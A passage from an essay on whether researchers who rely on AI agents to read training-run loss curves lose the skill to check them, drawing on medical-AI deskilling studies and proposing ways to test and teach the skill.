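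It is hardest to judge whether people lose the ability to check the agent. We can only infer this loss for researchers, and the evidence from doctors conflicts. The Polish study suggests a loss, the Norwegian and Japanese ones don't, and none of them tested whether doctors could spot the software's mistakes. People in Vicente's experiment did pick up an AI's systematic error, which is the kind of error a human check is supposed to catch. But the trainees in He's experiment disagreed with the program 76% of the time when it was wrong and 14% of the time when it was right, though it was wrong on at most five scans in that part of the experiment.

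Machine-learning teams could get a clearer answer than the endoscopists did, because a team can show anyone the same log again, while a doctor can't re-examine patients as they were three months ago. A team could test its researchers on one set of recorded runs, have half of them read only summaries for three months while the others keep reading plots, and then test everyone on a second set. If half of each group took the two sets in the opposite order, any difference in difficulty between the sets would cancel out.

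### The case for letting the skill go

This may not matter much, because people may not need the skill for long. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI with calculators and autopilots, which took over tasks that people once had to do well. Agents already watch more runs than people can, and a model with two billion weights learned to forecast loss curves from 918 logs. If an agent reads curves better than any researcher and is always available, a researcher's unaided score matters little in practice.

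The rare-target effect strengthens this argument. Suppose the agent in the earlier example improves until it misses one failing run in 100 instead of one in ten. The runs it doesn't flag would then contain about one failure in 1,700, and having a person read them would be nearly useless. The team would do better to plant known failures among the agent's runs and count how many the agent catches, much as Evans and colleagues planted mammograms. Whoever does this would need to understand how training fails, but wouldn't need to be able to spot a failure at a glance.

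However, planted failures only test for problems that somebody has thought of. Most of the bugs and odd behaviors in the published case reports were ones nobody had anticipated, and experienced readers may stay useful longest for catching these. How long depends on how quickly agents get better at noticing things they weren't told to look for, and their scores on tests of this have been rising fast.

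Agents could also teach the skill better than ordinary work does. One processor can complete about 360 four-minute training runs in a day. Someone watching 24-day runs like SmolLM3's back to back would need almost 24 years to see as many. An agent could leave some of the short runs healthy and add a different fault to each of the others. It would then label each run by what it had done to it, not by its opinion of the curve, so it would be less likely to pass on its own misreadings as Vicente's AI did. A person could study all 360 runs in about 18 hours. Small models would still teach little about failures that take weeks to develop.

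There is some evidence that such teaching works. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a randomized study of 12 residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who practiced with a diagnostic program scored 52, those taught by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. The study is too small to show that the program equals an expert, but the program's advantage over studying alone was large. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reports better colonoscopies from doctors who had trained with detection software, though the study followed only six doctors.

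It is less clear how people who already have the skill can keep it. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution yet. Practicing with the software off is a plausible remedy, but busy people may mostly skip it unless it is required. Students at Calgary mostly skipped practice on heart rhythms when it was optional.
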